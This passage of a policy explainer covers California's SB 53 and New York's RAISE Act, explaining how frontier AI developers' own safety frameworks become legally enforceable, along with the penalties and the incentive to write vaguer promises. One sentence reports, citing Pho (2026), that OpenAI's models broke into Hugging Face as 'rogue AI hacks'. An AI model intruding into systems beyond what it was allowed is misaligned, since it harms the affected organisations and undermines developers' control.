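SB 53 also requires a public report with each new model, much like Hiroshima action 3. But it leaves out the actions on labelling AI-generated content, research priorities, global challenges and personal data. It covers only catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. Lawmakers wrote the part of the voluntary codes about the most serious dangers into law and left most of the rest voluntary.

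Some categories also shrank before SB 53 became law. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The final law only requires companies to describe how they use third parties. A later analysis by the California Legislature records that lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. This last change soon affected what companies had to report. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face.

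### How a company's own promise becomes enforceable

The imaginary developer from earlier releases a model only if it writes working attacks on no more than two of 50 known software flaws. When this rule was voluntary, the developer risked only its reputation by breaking it. Under SB 53, a large developer would be in a different position:

1. It describes the rule in its published framework, because the law requires it to explain how it sets thresholds.
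2. The law then obliges it to "implement" and "comply with" that framework.
3. If it releases a model that succeeded on four flaws, it has broken its own framework. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it was, according to the California Legislature.
4. If it claims that the model succeeded on only one, it may also have made a false statement about its compliance, which is a separate violation. It has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

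The developer chose the limit of two, so California can enforce the rule without deciding how much hacking ability is too much. But the developer can also change the rule. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though these provisions do not require the new limit to be as strict as the old one. If the model succeeded on four flaws, the developer could apparently raise the limit to five and then release the model lawfully.

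The law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, even outside the documents the law requires. A false answer about catastrophic risk in a Hiroshima report could therefore break California law. This gives some legal backing to a small part of the Hiroshima framework, for a small number of companies.

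The penalties are modest. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue, compared with the 3 per cent that the EU can impose. The share is much smaller for the largest developers, although fines for repeated violations would add up. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might well harm it more than the fine.

### New York's version

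New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to change it. She objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the act much closer to SB 53. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large frontier developers will have to publish risk frameworks and follow them from 1 January 2027. Penalties will be capped at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

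New York's financial regulator will enforce the act and has broad power to make rules under it. It might specify what a framework should contain, which would make companies' promises easier to compare and audit. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes, so a developer may soon have to defend the same framework in three states.

### Do companies promise less when promises bind?

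Laws of this kind give companies another reason to write "may" instead of "will", because the state can enforce almost nothing against a company that promised only to consider a pause. The law limits this tactic a little by requiring frameworks to address all ten subjects, but a company can address a subject without committing to much.

Some of the timing fits the worry that the law makes companies promise less. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and Zhu's figures on weakened commitments also fit. But companies were softening their language before the law existed. For example, xAI's promise to notify law enforcement had become vaguer by August 2025, a month before SB 53 passed. Competition, or second thoughts about what was practical, could explain such changes equally well. The fuller frameworks that leading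 developers published as legal deadlines approached suggest the opposite effect. Nobody has yet shown that the law made companies promise less, but the incentive is clear enough that regulators should expect it.

Vaguer promises would also weaken voluntary reporting, since many Hiroshima answers refer readers to the same frameworks. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to be vague by setting a minimum that every framework must contain, so that a company could not lower its legal risk by removing a number or a deadline. The EU code does some of this by specifying what signatories must assess, document and report. California mostly lets each developer decide how much to promise, then holds it to what it wrote.
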